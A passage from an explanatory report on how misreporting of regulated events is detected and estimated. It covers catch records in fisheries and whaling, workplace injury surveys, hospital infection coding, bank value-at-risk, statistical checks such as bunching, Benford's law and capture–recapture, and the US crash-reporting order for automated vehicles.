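Now suppose the scientists have a good survey every year but don't know how fast the stock grows. They see it fall by 10,000 tonnes a year with a reported catch of only 15,000, so they infer that it grows by 5,000 a year before fishing. Managers who want to stop the decline set the quota at 5,000 tonnes, although the stock could sustain 20,000. Honest crews lose three quarters of their catch, and the quota still fails if other crews ignore it.

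Real assessments combine several kinds of data, and the fleet often supplies more than one. For southern bluefin tuna, the main measure of abundance was how many fish Japanese boats reported per hook. If crews had caught the missing tuna on hooks they logged, the true catch rates were higher than reported and the measure was wrong. If they had used hooks they never logged, scientists could keep the measure and add the missing tonnes to the catch. The commission's scientists could not determine which hooks had caught the missing fish. They considered it most realistic that between 25% and 75% came from logged fishing, an estimate that is hard to reconcile with the observer data.

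Soviet fleets in the North Pacific illegally killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. From these records, the IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males. To relieve the pressure on males, it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres, which encouraged whalers to take the smaller females, which were already badly depleted.

In the early 1960s, three experts appointed by the IWC to assess Antarctic whales found that Soviet catch rates made no sense compared with those of other countries, so they ignored most of the Soviet rates. This kept the false rates out of their analysis, but they still could not tell how many whales were missing from the Soviet reports. Meanwhile, two Soviet fleets took about 25,000 humpbacks in two seasons, and shore stations in Australia and New Zealand closed because too few whales were left.

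Misreporting may have affected quotas in the Baltic, but the effect has not been measured. FishSec's *The 20 year Baltic Sea scandal* (2019) quotes the international body that advises on Baltic quotas as warning that crews were again recording sprat as herring, and that this might affect its assessment. The body had not quantified the problem. According to FishSec's *Pelagic trawlers report false catch figures and undermine sustainable management* (2019), when inspections found large discrepancies that year, Sweden's minister for rural affairs pointed out that she relied on this advice and that the advice was based on reported catches.

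The claims about Rafael's influence are harder to assess. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group that wanted a severe sentence, noted that scientists had lost confidence in some of the models for cod and yellowtail flounder, species that he had misreported or fished illegally. It called the coincidence striking but conceded that probably nobody would ever establish a causal link. Its suggestion that false figures helped him obtain his large quota shares is weaker. The agency allocated those shares in 2010 from ten years of past catches, but the misreporting in the criminal case began in 2012. Recording cod as haddock before the allocation would also have reduced his cod share.

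### Why these cases are not typical

Researchers could recalculate these catches only because a second record happened to exist. Soviet biologists kept papers that were illegal to reveal. Most southern bluefin tuna went to one country, which published auction statistics. Rafael described his methods to undercover agents posing as buyers. If he had turned them away, the official record might still list his 355 tonnes of fish as haddock.

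An average of the known reporting rates would be a poor guide to fisheries in general, because large frauds are more likely to attract an investigation and so are overrepresented among the known cases. Suppose ten fisheries out of 100 report half of their catch and the other 90 report 95%, an average of 90.5%. If researchers recalculate the catches of six of the ten and nine of the 90, the average in their sample is 77%.

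A market review can also underestimate catches, because it covers only fish that were sold and misses unwanted fish that crews dump at sea. The best-hidden catches may never appear in any study. Collecting more studies does not solve this. Poseidon's *Review of Studies Estimating IUU Fishing and the Methodologies Utilized* examined 44 estimates of illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing and found that they could not be combined into a global total, because they left out some fisheries and ocean areas, overlapped in others and tended to concentrate on industrial fleets, often foreign ones.

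## Injury, hospital and bank reports checked against other records

A skipper who throws fish overboard usually also decides what goes in the logbook. In a factory, hospital or bank, several people handle a report, so there are more ways for an event to be left out by accident and more people who might object to a lie.

### What an injury costs the employer

American employers record work injuries in a log under the rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys about 165,000 private workplaces a year and uses the log entries to calculate national injury rates. BLS keeps each employer's answers confidential, so employers risk little penalty by reporting injuries in the survey. Recording them in the log is riskier because OSHA inspectors read it.

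Most employers must also buy workers' compensation insurance, which pays an injured worker's medical bills and part of the lost wages. Insurers generally charge larger employers more after costly claims. Many clients won't hire a contractor whose recorded injury rate is above a certain limit, and some companies pay managers or whole crews a bonus for a low rate. At a contractor with 50 full-time workers, one more recorded injury raises the annual rate by two per 100 workers, which could be enough to lose a contract. If the whole crew shares the bonus, an injured worker's colleagues may also want the injury to go unreported. Most of the event penalty, f, therefore comes from insurers, clients and bonus schemes rather than fines.

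### Matching the survey with compensation claims

A compensation claim provides a second record of the same injury. It isn't fully independent, because the employer usually files the first report. But injured workers lose money if nobody files a claim, and they lose none if the employer leaves the injury out of its log.

In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed By the Current National Surveillance System?* (2006), Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues compared the two records for Michigan from 1999 to 2001, matching people who had been off work for more than seven days. Together the records contained about 79,400 such cases a year. The BLS survey had 30,800 of them, or 39%. From the overlap, they estimated that another 15,700 cases were in neither record, which lowers the survey's share to 32%. In a wider comparison of five databases, about a tenth of all cases came from companies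 that had reported none to the survey.

Rosenman and colleagues conclude that Michigan had about 869,000 work injuries and illnesses a year, three times the official 282,000. That total is much less certain than the 39% figure, because it assumes employers leave out minor cases as often as serious ones. Two earlier checks of employers' records, cited in the paper, found that employers were two to three times as likely to leave out injuries with lost workdays as injuries in general. The compensation records also included claims that employers disputed, and some of those injuries may not have happened at work.

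Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, used only paid claims, from six other states between 1998 and 2001. They estimated what share of the injuries that qualified for wage benefits reached each record:

| State | In compensation records | In the BLS survey | In the BLS survey, if the records are strongly linked |
|---|---|---|---|
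| Washington | 93% | 55% | 52% |
| West Virginia | 91% | 76% | 71% |
| Oregon | 77% | 56% | 45% |
| Wisconsin | 75% | 65% | 53% |
| New Mexico | 67% | 51% | 37% |
| Minnesota | 65% | 68% | 53% |

The last column corrects for employers who report an injury to both systems or to neither. These employers increase the overlap between the two lists, which makes both look more complete than they are. Even without this correction, the survey missed almost 340,000 of roughly 850,000 injuries.

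The reason for the under-reporting is much harder to establish. Employers in all six states follow the same survey rules, so a uniform national penalty can't explain why the reporting rate, r, ranges from 51% to 76%. Boden and Ozonoff mention employers' fear that a high injury rate will bring an OSHA inspection, but they also give several innocent explanations. The person who keeps the log does it as a minor task and may not know the rules. Some wrongly assume that an injury counts only if it qualifies for compensation. Some injuries come to light only after the employer has returned the survey.

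The BLS article *Examining evidence on whether BLS undercounts workplace injuries and illnesses* (2008) notes that some research puts the undercount between 20% and 70%, while other research conflicts with those estimates. Congress then paid for more record matching and for interviews with employers about how they record cases, according to the bureau's *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data*.

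Later figures from Michigan cover injuries that required hospitalization, which employers must report directly to OSHA. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* identified 2,887 such workers from 2016 to 2018, of whom employers had reported 1,260, or 44%. This percentage overstates how often employers report, because the total includes 649 workers whom only employers had reported. Of the 2,238 workers whom hospitals reported to the state, employers had reported only 611 to OSHA, or 27%. Employers also sent in 257 reports that did not qualify, including heart attacks and injuries from car crashes. An employer trying to hide injuries would be unlikely to report those, so confusion about the rules probably explains some of the missing reports too.

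Workers may also have reasons not to report injuries. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* compared two national registers and estimated that about 14% of injuries were in neither. The share was 22.6% among workers in precarious jobs and 15% among those in standard employment. Workers on short contracts may well fear that they won't get another contract if they report an injury, though precarious workers may also know less about how to report.

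### States with few injuries and many deaths

An employer can leave a strained back out of the injury log, but a death usually leaves other records, such as a death certificate. The BLS has counted fatal injuries from several sources since a 1987 report showed that its estimates missed half of sudden work-related deaths. If employers in some states leave out more non-fatal injuries than employers elsewhere, those states should look safer by their injury rate than by their death rate.

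In *States with low non‐fatal injury rates have high fatality rates and vice‐versa*, Mendeloff and Burns (2013) found this pattern in construction. The states with few reported injuries and many deaths were more often Southern, with low compensation benefits, low wages and weak unions, as Safety+Health magazine reported. In *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*, Mendeloff and Gray (2020) extended the comparison to 24 states from 1996 to 2014, excluding deaths from road crashes and violence, which have little to do with building sites.

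Construction employers in Georgia reported half as many injuries per worker as those in Wisconsin, yet Georgia's death rate was 2.5 times as high. If both states had the same number of injuries per death, the share of injuries reported in Georgia would be only a fifth of the share in Wisconsin. This estimate is rough, and the two states are an extreme pair. Across all 24 states, the correlation between injury and death rates was −0.37. If the two rates were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, seven or eight times in 100. But dangerous sites should cause more injuries as well as more deaths, so accurate figures should show a positive correlation, and a negative one is more surprising than that probability suggests. Mendeloff and Gray also found negative correlations in each half of the period and among specialist contractors, although these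 checks involve many of the same states and years.

Injuries may go unreported more because workers gain little by reporting them than because employers face a penalty. In states where injured workers wait seven days for compensation, and so gain less by reporting, reported injury rates are 30% to 40% lower than in states with a three-day wait. Mendeloff and Gray suspect that fewer claims also make workplaces less safe, because employers save money and learn less about their hazards.

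Misreading these figures can affect policy. In 1999, when the federal government proposed requiring firms to set up safety programmes, opponents pointed to California, Washington and Oregon, which already required such programmes and had above-average rates of injuries with lost workdays. But death rates in all three states were well below average.

### Infections marked as present on admission

In October 2008, Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, stopped paying hospitals to treat several kinds of hospital-acquired infection that they can usually prevent. It still pays if the hospital marks the infection as present on admission, which typically means staff detected it within 48 hours. Since October 2014, hospitals with high infection rates have faced a further penalty.

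A hospital can therefore avoid the loss by changing one mark on a claim. Comparing claims from before and after 2008 can't show how often this happens, because claims before then did not say where the patient had caught the infection. In *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, Bastani, Goh and Bayati compared states instead. Eight states already required hospitals to file detailed reports on infections and other harm to patients, including details such as the patient's record number and the cause, which made false reports easier to catch. They examined almost a million Medicare hospital stays from 2009 and 2010 for two common infections caused by catheters and similar lines.

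After adjusting for differences between patients, Bastani and colleagues found that hospitals in the eight strict states marked 1.2 fewer infections per 1,000 stays as present on admission in their claims, and 0.5 more as acquired in hospital, than hospitals in other states. Yet the hospitals in the strict states scored better on quality of care and were quicker at time-sensitive tasks, so they should have caused fewer infections and detected more on arrival. Sicker patients in the other states could explain the higher number present on admission there, but not the lower number acquired in hospital. Hospitals in the other states most likely relabelled some infections or left them out.

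Bastani and colleagues estimate that 10,817 (18.5%) of the 58,520 infections that these hospitals marked as present on admission each year were acquired in hospital. They put the cost to Medicare at about $200 million a year. Most of that sum comes from an estimated 1,561 bloodstream infections, with a plausible range of 99 to 3,023.

They call the estimate of 10,817 conservative because it assumes that hospitals in the strict states never relabel infections. But it also assumes that, after the adjustments, patients in other states are no more likely to arrive with an infection. If relabelling were the whole explanation, the infections missing from one category in the strict states should appear in the other, and fewer than half do. Better care in those states, or chance, could account for the rest. If their patients arrived with fewer infections, though, the estimate is too high.

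Direct checks of medical records have produced conflicting results. A review of 80 records at the University of Michigan's hospitals found that staff rarely coded urinary infections as hospital-acquired and often marked them as present on admission when the record showed otherwise. The health department's inspector general reviewed a few hundred records nationwide and found very little relabelling. Both samples were small, and such reviews are expensive because they need medical experts.

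This does not prove fraud, because nurses usually notice the infection but the specialist coders who turn medical notes into claims may never learn when it began. The direction of the errors is more suspicious, since hospitals also tend to record more serious illness when doing so raises their payments. The research institute RAND linked $14.6 billion of hospital payments in 2019 to changes in coding since 2011, according to Medical Economics' *Are hospitals upcoding patients to boost revenue*. Random mistakes would not consistently raise payments, although more complete record-keeping might.

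Closer checking seems to reduce misreporting. Bastani and colleagues cite earlier research which found that for-profit hospitals exaggerated diagnoses much less often after Medicare increased its audits. In their own data, a state reporting system alone made no significant difference to how hospitals coded infections. Claims were more credible in states that required details about the patient, perhaps because an auditor could then find the medical record.

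### Trading losses larger than predicted

Value-at-risk is a bank's estimate of a loss that its trading losses should rarely exceed. If the one-day figure at the 99% level is $100 million, the bank should lose more than that on only one trading day in 100.

Banks calculate value-at-risk with their own models, and regulators use it to decide how much capital, broadly shareholders' money, a bank must have to absorb trading losses. A low figure reduces the requirement at first, but the requirement rises later if losses exceed the figure too often. Days when they do are called exceptions. Under the international rules in force in the years studied, a bank with four or fewer exceptions in a year multiplied its value-at-risk by three. The multiplier then rose in steps to four at ten exceptions.

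The higher multiplier is a weak penalty for under-reporting. A bank that reports only 75% of its true value-at-risk and receives the maximum multiplier must hold capital of 0.75 × 4 = 3 times the true figure, the same as an honest bank. If it reports less than 75%, it needs less capital than the honest bank even after regulators catch it. Any further deterrent has to come from closer supervision or from the threat that regulators will stop the bank from using its own model.

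*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) covers 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions per quarter, and these banks averaged 0.54. From 2002 to 2006, they had only 0.09 per quarter, so they were overstating their risk, by nearly 30% if daily results followed a bell curve. In the crisis years from 2007 to 2009, the number rose to 1.52, and afterwards it fell to 0.15.

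The banks may have deliberately overstated their risk as a precaution, because a fifth exception brings extra scrutiny as well as a higher multiplier. The overstatement could also be a side effect of calm markets, since models that use several years of price data still include earlier, more volatile periods. In either case, these banks did not always understate their risk when they could.

The rise during the crisis doesn't prove under-reporting either, because markets moved so violently that honestly built models failed too. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks within the same quarter, and each bank with its own average. A bank whose equity (shareholders' money as a share of assets) was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. They calculate that such a bank understated its value-at-risk by about 20%. The effect was larger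 at banks with big trading operations and after a fall in the bank's share price. In the last quarter of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the effect reached 4.35 extra exceptions.

Banks with little capital might simply have had bad models. To test this, Begley and colleagues used the threshold of five exceptions. A bank just below it has a strong reason to be careful, while a bank already above it will face the extra scrutiny anyway. Banks on course to stay below the threshold averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, and those on course to exceed it averaged 2.38. This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because it includes only 24 quarterly observations just above the threshold, and banks with many recent exceptions may well have worse models. Low capital was also associated with a larger increase in exceptions above the threshold than below it, which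 is stronger evidence that banks were trying to save capital.

The risk figures and the exceptions came from the banks' own published accounts. The researchers read the filings of 41 banks but excluded some that published too little detail. If the excluded banks understated their risk the most, the study underestimates the problem.

More recent work examines how a bank could arrive at a low risk figure. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk varied systematically with the simulation method, holding period and amount of past data a bank chose, and that banks with low equity chose less conservative methods. Sizova separately also found under-reporting in a larger data set than Begley and colleagues used. American regulators proposed new capital requirements for banks of all sizes on 19 March 2026, according to Columbia Law School's blog.

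Banks can also look stronger without changing their risk models. After a European capital exercise in 2011, banks raised their official capital by changing what they deducted from it, without a matching increase in equity or any reduction in risk. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (Mosk, Ongena and colleagues) found that this practice varied widely between countries, which suggests that some national authorities tolerated it.

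### Omission, reclassification and optimistic modelling

What an auditor can prove depends on how an event was left out of the count. If an employer omits an injury, the auditor can look for the injured person's name in another list. Finding the name there but not in the employer's records proves that a particular report is missing, though not that the employer left it out on purpose.

A relabelled infection is harder to notice because it stays in the hospital's records and the total number of infections doesn't change. The auditor has to look for an excess of cases in the category it was moved to. For an individual case, the medical record may show which label is correct, unless nobody tested the patient in the first two days, so relabelling may be hardest to detect at hospitals that test late or carelessly.

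A bank can model its risk optimistically without making a false entry. Whether to use one year of price data or three is a matter of judgement, and *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) notes that supervisors approve banks' internal models. A bank can therefore say that it used an approved method and that markets were unusually rough. One large loss does not prove that the model was optimistic, because even a perfect model should produce two or three exceptions a year.

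Even a full year of results leaves considerable doubt about whether a bank has understated its value-at-risk. If daily results are independent and follow a bell curve, a bank that understates it by 20% should have about eight exceptions a year. Roughly one such bank in ten would still have fewer than five and avoid the higher multiplier, while about one honest bank in ten would have five or more and be given it. Regulators could reduce both errors by counting exceptions over several years, but a bank short of capital would then have even longer before any penalty.

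## Statistical tests for misreported counts

The checks on injuries, infections and trading losses all used information from outside the record itself, but some statistical tests need only the reports. These tests are designed to detect altered numbers, so a record can pass all of them and still omit most of what happened. Finding unrecorded events usually requires other methods.

### Too many values just below a limit

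If a penalty starts when a reading passes a fixed limit, a party slightly over the limit can escape it with a much smaller lie than a party far over. False readings should therefore pile up just below the limit and leave a gap just above it, a pattern called bunching. The auditors' readings in Gujarat showed this pattern.

Chinese cities had a similar incentive in the 2000s. They measured their own air pollution, and the central government counted their "blue-sky days", on which an air pollution index stayed within 100. Between 2006 and 2010, a city received all 20 points for air quality in an annual assessment if at least 85% of its days qualified, and none if fewer than 30% did. Such results affected local officials' chances of promotion. In 2007 Chengdu reported 52 days with an index just under the cutoff and none just over it, according to Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*.

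Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for bunching in daily readings from 2001 to 2010, including confidential figures for individual pollutants. They concentrated on PM10, airborne particles that were responsible for 74% of the days that missed the blue-sky standard. For each city, they sorted the readings into narrow bins and counted the days in each. They then fitted one smooth curve to the bins below the limit and another to the bins above it, and compared the heights of the two curves at the limit:

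θ = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below)

If a city reports honestly, the curves should meet and θ should be close to zero. If days just below the limit are twice as common as days just above it, θ is −0.69.

In 61 of 111 cities, including Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing, the drop at the limit was statistically significant at the 5% level. If all 111 cities had reported honestly, about five or six would have failed the test by chance, so chance explains little of this result. The number of cities that fail depends on how wide a range of readings the curves cover. Ghanem and Zhang found no such pattern for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide. These pollutants rarely prevented a city from recording a blue-sky day, so cities had little reason to cheat on them.

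Real efforts to reduce pollution can also push readings below a limit. Some cities temporarily closed factories to meet their targets. Ghanem and Zhang argue that such efforts would produce a hump in the distribution below the limit but no sudden drop at it, because no city can control its air precisely enough to land just below. This argument is convincing for air pollution, but much less so for quantities that a party controls exactly. If skippers stop fishing as soon as they fill their quotas, the distribution of reported catches would drop suddenly at the quota even if nobody lied.

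An artificial scale can also mislead. The index converts concentrations into points with a formula whose slope changes at certain values. For sulphur dioxide, this makes honest readings about three times as common just above 100 as just below it, which could hide a lot of cheating. Ghanem and Zhang therefore tested the concentrations instead.

A city could also cheat without failing the test by subtracting the same amount from every reading, which would shift the whole curve without creating a drop at the limit. A strong test result also doesn't show how many days a city falsified. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) developed a separate method for that in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China’s Air Pollution Data* and estimated that Beijing had manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of its reported blue-sky days, depending on the year.

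Missing data can cause bunching. A daily average for PM10 was valid with only 12 hours of measurements, so a city could lower its average without falsifying any measurement by discarding the worst hours and blaming faulty equipment.

### First digits

In many large collections of numbers, more entries start with 1 than with any other digit. Benford's law gives the share that start with the digit d as

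log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

which is 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and only 4.6% for 9. The law tends to hold when the numbers spread over several powers of ten. An amount of 100 has to double before it stops starting with 1, while an amount of 900 has to grow by only a ninth before it stops starting with 9. People who invent numbers usually don't reproduce this pattern, so auditors compare the first digits in a set of accounts with the expected shares.

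*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) applied the test to the US Toxics Release Inventory, in which industrial plants report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. Reported air emissions had fallen by 48% during the 1990s. According to *Validity and Self-Reported Data* (Long, Stretesky and colleagues, 2023), de Marchi and Hamilton compared plants' reports for 12 air pollutants with readings from more than 5,000 government monitors within 50 km. If the first digits of the monitor readings for a pollutant became steadily rarer from 1 to 9, they expected the same pattern in the plants' reports. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not follow the pattern.

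De Marchi and Hamilton conclude that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for those two chemicals. Plants that estimate their emissions crudely or round them heavily could produce the same odd digits, so the result doesn't prove that anyone lied. The lead figures may have improved since. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahran, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) uses Benford's law to examine reports before and after the EPA changed its rules in 2001.

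Passing the test is even weaker evidence of honesty. If every plant reported half of its emissions, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying all the numbers by a constant doesn't change the pattern. Leaving out entries at random doesn't change it either. The digits therefore can't show whether emissions really fell by 48%. The monitors were more useful for that question, and the concentrations they measured did not always fall as much as the emissions the plants reported.

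A few invented numbers among many real ones are also hard to detect. Suppose somebody invents 5% of 1,000 entries and uses each first digit equally often. The share of entries starting with 1 falls from 30.1% to about 29.2%, but chance alone can move it by almost three percentage points. In *The Problem Of False Negative Results In The Use Of Digit Analysis*, Linville had graduate students create data and found that the usual digit tests missed the suspicious entries unless they were more than 10% of the total.

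Combining many kinds of data makes this problem worse. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) found that total releases at 7,684 sites followed Benford's Law closely and interpreted this as evidence that errors and manipulation were not widespread. But those totals combined many chemicals, so they could hide misreporting limited to lead. They also excluded plants that never filed a report, which are often the ones the EPA pursues when it enforces the reporting rules.

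### Inferring hidden events from a related quantity

An unrecorded event may still affect something that others measure. Dutch boats that trawl for sole must use nets with a mesh of at least 80 mm. Crews can reduce the mesh to about half that size by weaving lines through the net or putting a second net inside it. If inspectors approach, crews can haul the net in hard enough to break the evidence. Inspectors catch only one or two boats a year. In a sample of logbooks, crews reported nets of legal size on 99.3% of days.

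*Unseen annihilation* (Kastoryano and Vollaard, 2023) looks for signs of illegal nets in auction records, which sort landed sole by size. A smaller mesh catches more small fish, so their share of the landings should rise when crews use one. The Netherlands has a single inspection ship for its offshore waters, and it stops patrolling for whole weeks during holidays, maintenance and missions abroad. The paper compares landings in 37 weeks without patrols to landings in 41 adjacent weeks with patrols.

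Small sole made up 29% of the landed weight on average, and their share was 0.56 percentage points lower when the ship was patrolling. This small difference is statistically significant because the data cover 6,617 weekly landings by 121 boats. Kastoryano and Vollaard estimate that about 14% of boats used illegal nets in response to the ship's absence. This comparison would not detect boats that used them every week.

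The method fails if patrols affect the size of landed fish in some other way. Crews might fish in different places when the ship is out, but tracking data showed no clear difference. Comparing adjacent weeks also limits the effect of the seasons. Trips were about an hour longer in weeks with patrols, which makes sense if legal nets catch fish more slowly.

The auction records have weaknesses too. When inspectors visited one Dutch auction in 2021, 19 of 21 boats had landed undersized flatfish without keeping them separate from the larger fish. If crews did this more often when the ship was away, the share of small sole would rise even with legal nets. Inspections in port don't follow the ship's schedule, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

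Estimating how many fish died unrecorded requires further assumptions. Kastoryano and Vollaard combined their results with those of a research voyage on which scientists had counted the fish that an 80 mm net and a 40 mm net would catch. They estimated that during the unpatrolled weeks of a year, the boats caught an extra 44,000 sole of saleable size and about 750,000 undersized ones, 17 times as many. In their earlier draft, *Nautical Patrol and Illegal Fishing Practices* (2022), the ratio was about seven. The estimate of dead fish is therefore much less reliable than the finding that crews respond to patrols.

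### Trips with and without an observer

Where observers join some trips, an analyst can estimate the reporting rate, r, on unobserved trips by dividing the number of events that crews report per unobserved trip by the number they report per observed trip. This ratio equals r if crews report everything when an observer is aboard and the two sets of trips are otherwise alike. On those assumptions, the roughly thirteenfold difference on New Zealand snapper boats outside the camera trial would mean that crews without an observer reported about 8% of the birds they caught.

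The assumption that observed and unobserved trips are alike can easily be wrong. Suppose crews report six turtles per 100 observed trips and two per 100 unobserved trips, which suggests that r is a third. If the agency sends observers to areas where turtles are twice as common, the unobserved trips actually caught three per 100, and r is two thirds. But if crews avoid turtle areas when an observer is aboard and so halve their turtle catch, the unobserved trips caught 12 per 100, and r is a sixth.

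Choosing the observed trips at random would prevent selection bias, but crews could still behave differently when an observer is aboard. To look for such changes, analysts can compare quantities that someone other than the crew records on every trip, such as the landed weight and the boat's position. If these differ between observed and unobserved trips, the two sets are probably not comparable. If they match, the comparison is more credible, though crews could still be taking more care with turtles when an observer is watching.

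### Two lists of the same events

Capture–recapture gets its name from biologists who mark the animals they catch, release them and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for two lists of events. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ events, and m events appear on both, the estimated true count is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports from companies and 30 from victims, and 12 events appear on both lists. The companies reported 12 of the 30 events that victims reported, or 40%. If they also reported 40% of all events, there were 100 events in total. The two lists contain 58 different events, so 42 would be on neither list.

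The calculation assumes that companies are as likely to report an event that a victim reports as one that no victim reports. Serious events often break this assumption because they are more likely to reach both lists. If the regulator sorts the same reports by severity, the result could look like this:

| | Company reports | Victim reports | On both lists | Estimated N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious events | 15 | 12 | 9 | 20 |
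| Minor events | 25 | 18 | 3 | 150 |
| All events, without sorting | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 |

When the events are sorted by severity, the estimate is 170 instead of 100. Serious events produced most of the overlap, which made both lists look more complete than they were. Sorting corrects this only if the regulator knows what makes events likely to appear on both lists. The studies that matched injury surveys with compensation claims had the same problem.

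Dependence between the lists can also make the estimate too high. If companies pay some victims to keep quiet and then report those events themselves, fewer events will appear on both lists. With an overlap of six instead of 12, the estimate doubles to 200. Clerical errors can also inflate the estimate. If three of the 12 matches go unnoticed because the two lists give different dates, it rises to 133.

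Even if the lists are independent and the matching is perfect, an overlap of 12 is so small that the true count could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to 150. The estimate also excludes events that neither list could ever contain, such as a fish dumped at night in front of a silent crew.

### Estimating what inspectors miss

An inspector may find nothing because the plant is complying or because the inspection was poor. Around 1990, the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed detection-controlled estimation to deal with this problem and applied it to tax audits, among other things. The analyst writes one equation for V, the probability that a party broke the rules, and another for D, the probability that an inspector finds a violation if there is one. V might depend on a taxpayer's income and D on the inspector's experience. An inspector then records a violation with probability V × D and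 none with probability 1 − V × D. A computer searches for the coefficients in both equations that make the actual inspection results most likely.

V × D, like N × r, is a product of two unknowns, so to separate them the analyst needs something that affects detection but not violations. Differences between inspectors can work if the agency assigns inspectors without regard to which plants look suspicious. If inspector A finds violations at 30% of plants and inspector B at 15% of similar plants, B evidently misses at least half of the violations.

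The number of violations that inspector A misses is harder to determine. If A finds everything, 30% of plants are in violation, but if A finds only half, 60% are. The inspection results fit both possibilities equally well. To choose between them, analysts have to assume either that the best inspectors miss almost nothing or that the two equations have a particular mathematical form. The estimated difference between inspectors is therefore more trustworthy than the estimated number of violations. If the agency sends its best inspectors to the worst plants, even the difference is unreliable.

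### When a fall in reports could be chance

Before interpreting a drop in reports as fewer events or less honesty, analysts should check whether chance could explain it. Suppose reports drop from 20 one year to 12 the next. The standard model for such counts, the Poisson distribution, assumes that events occur independently at a steady average rate. If that rate was the same in both years, each of the 32 reports was equally likely to come from either year, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12, in either direction, is about 21.5%.

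Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. This fall does not meet that threshold; the count would have had to drop to eight. The data are compatible with anything from a 73% fall in the underlying rate to a 29% rise.

This does not show that nothing changed. If the average really had fallen from 20 to 12, a comparison of two years would detect it only about one time in four. A fall from 200 to 120 is the same percentage drop, but chance would produce it about once in 100,000 times. Combining counts from several years or companies can therefore help, if the reporting rules stayed the same.

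Real events are often less independent than the model assumes. One software fault can cause several incidents, and a net can catch several birds at once. If every event in the example produced two reports, the fall was from ten events to six, and chance would produce a gap at least that large 45% of the time. A fall is also less informative if somebody chose the starting year because it was unusually bad, since an ordinary year would look like an improvement.

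### Reports per trip, hour or test run

A count is easier to interpret with a denominator, which measures how much activity could have produced the events. Suppose the 20 reports came from 1,000 fishing trips. If the 12 reports in the following year came from 600 trips, the rate was two per 100 trips in both years, and the smaller number of trips is enough to explain the fall in reports. If the 12 reports came from 2,000 trips, the rate fell from 2 to 0.6 per 100, and chance alone would produce a change that large only about once in 1,000 times.

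The denominator of an incident rate has to match the risk. If boats start making longer trips, the number of hooks or hours at sea is a better measure than the number of trips. For software tests, the number of runs could mislead if they become longer or the software gets access to more systems. A party that reports both its incidents and its activity can also lower its rate by exaggerating the activity, so an independent record of activity, such as satellite tracking, is preferable.

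Dividing by activity removes the part of a change that comes from doing more or less of it, but it doesn't separate events from reporting:

R / trips = (N / trips) × r

A denominator, such as hours of operation, can also show which companies with no reported incidents deserve attention. If comparable companies report three incidents per 1,000 hours, a company that operates for 2,000 hours should report about six, and the chance that it reports none is about 0.25%. A company that operates for only 100 hours has about a 74% chance of reporting none, so a report of zero is not suspicious. The busier company may still be honest if its work is safer than the others', and an inspector would have to visit to find out. If all the companies under-report to the same extent, comparing them will not reveal it.

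## Crash reports from automated vehicles

Automated vehicles probably have the longest mandatory incident record of any AI product. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, issued a Standing General Order requiring companies to report certain crashes. The order applied to 108 companies, including carmakers, robotics firms and ride-hailing services, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). Laws requiring incident reports from developers of the most capable AI models are more recent.

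The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all of the driving in at least some circumstances, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, both steers and controls speed, but a human driver must stay attentive throughout. A company must report a serious crash on a public road if either kind of system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the driver or the software switched it off just before the crash. Robotaxi companies must also report many minor crashes.

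At first, companies had one day to report a crash and ten days to send an update, as the law firm Buchalter (2023) explains. They now have five days to report a serious crash after receiving "notice", which NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines as information from any source, verified or not, including news stories and lawsuits. The order does not penalize the crash itself, so the event penalty, f, comes from consequences such as a recall, a lawsuit or bad publicity. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

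A company only has to report crashes that it learns about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that most Level 2 cars belong to private owners and that some transmit little data, so the manufacturer may never hear of a crash. Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes. One receives an automatic signal in 90 of them, while the other hears about 20 from owners. If both report everything they know, the first appears to have 4.5 times as many crashes. A carmaker that installs better crash sensors therefore has more crashes to report, although it may want the data for other reasons.

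The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so the public can't calculate crash rates from the reports alone.

### New criteria in 2025

NHTSA changed the criteria on 16 June 2025. Several kinds of report became unnecessary:

| Event | Before | Since |
|---|---|---|
| A Level 2 car crashes and a vehicle needs towing, but nobody goes to hospital, no airbag opens and no pedestrian or cyclist is hit | Report | No report |
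| Another car bumps into a robotaxi and causes less than $1,000 of damage | Report | No report |
| Two companies have the same information about one crash | Two reports | One report |

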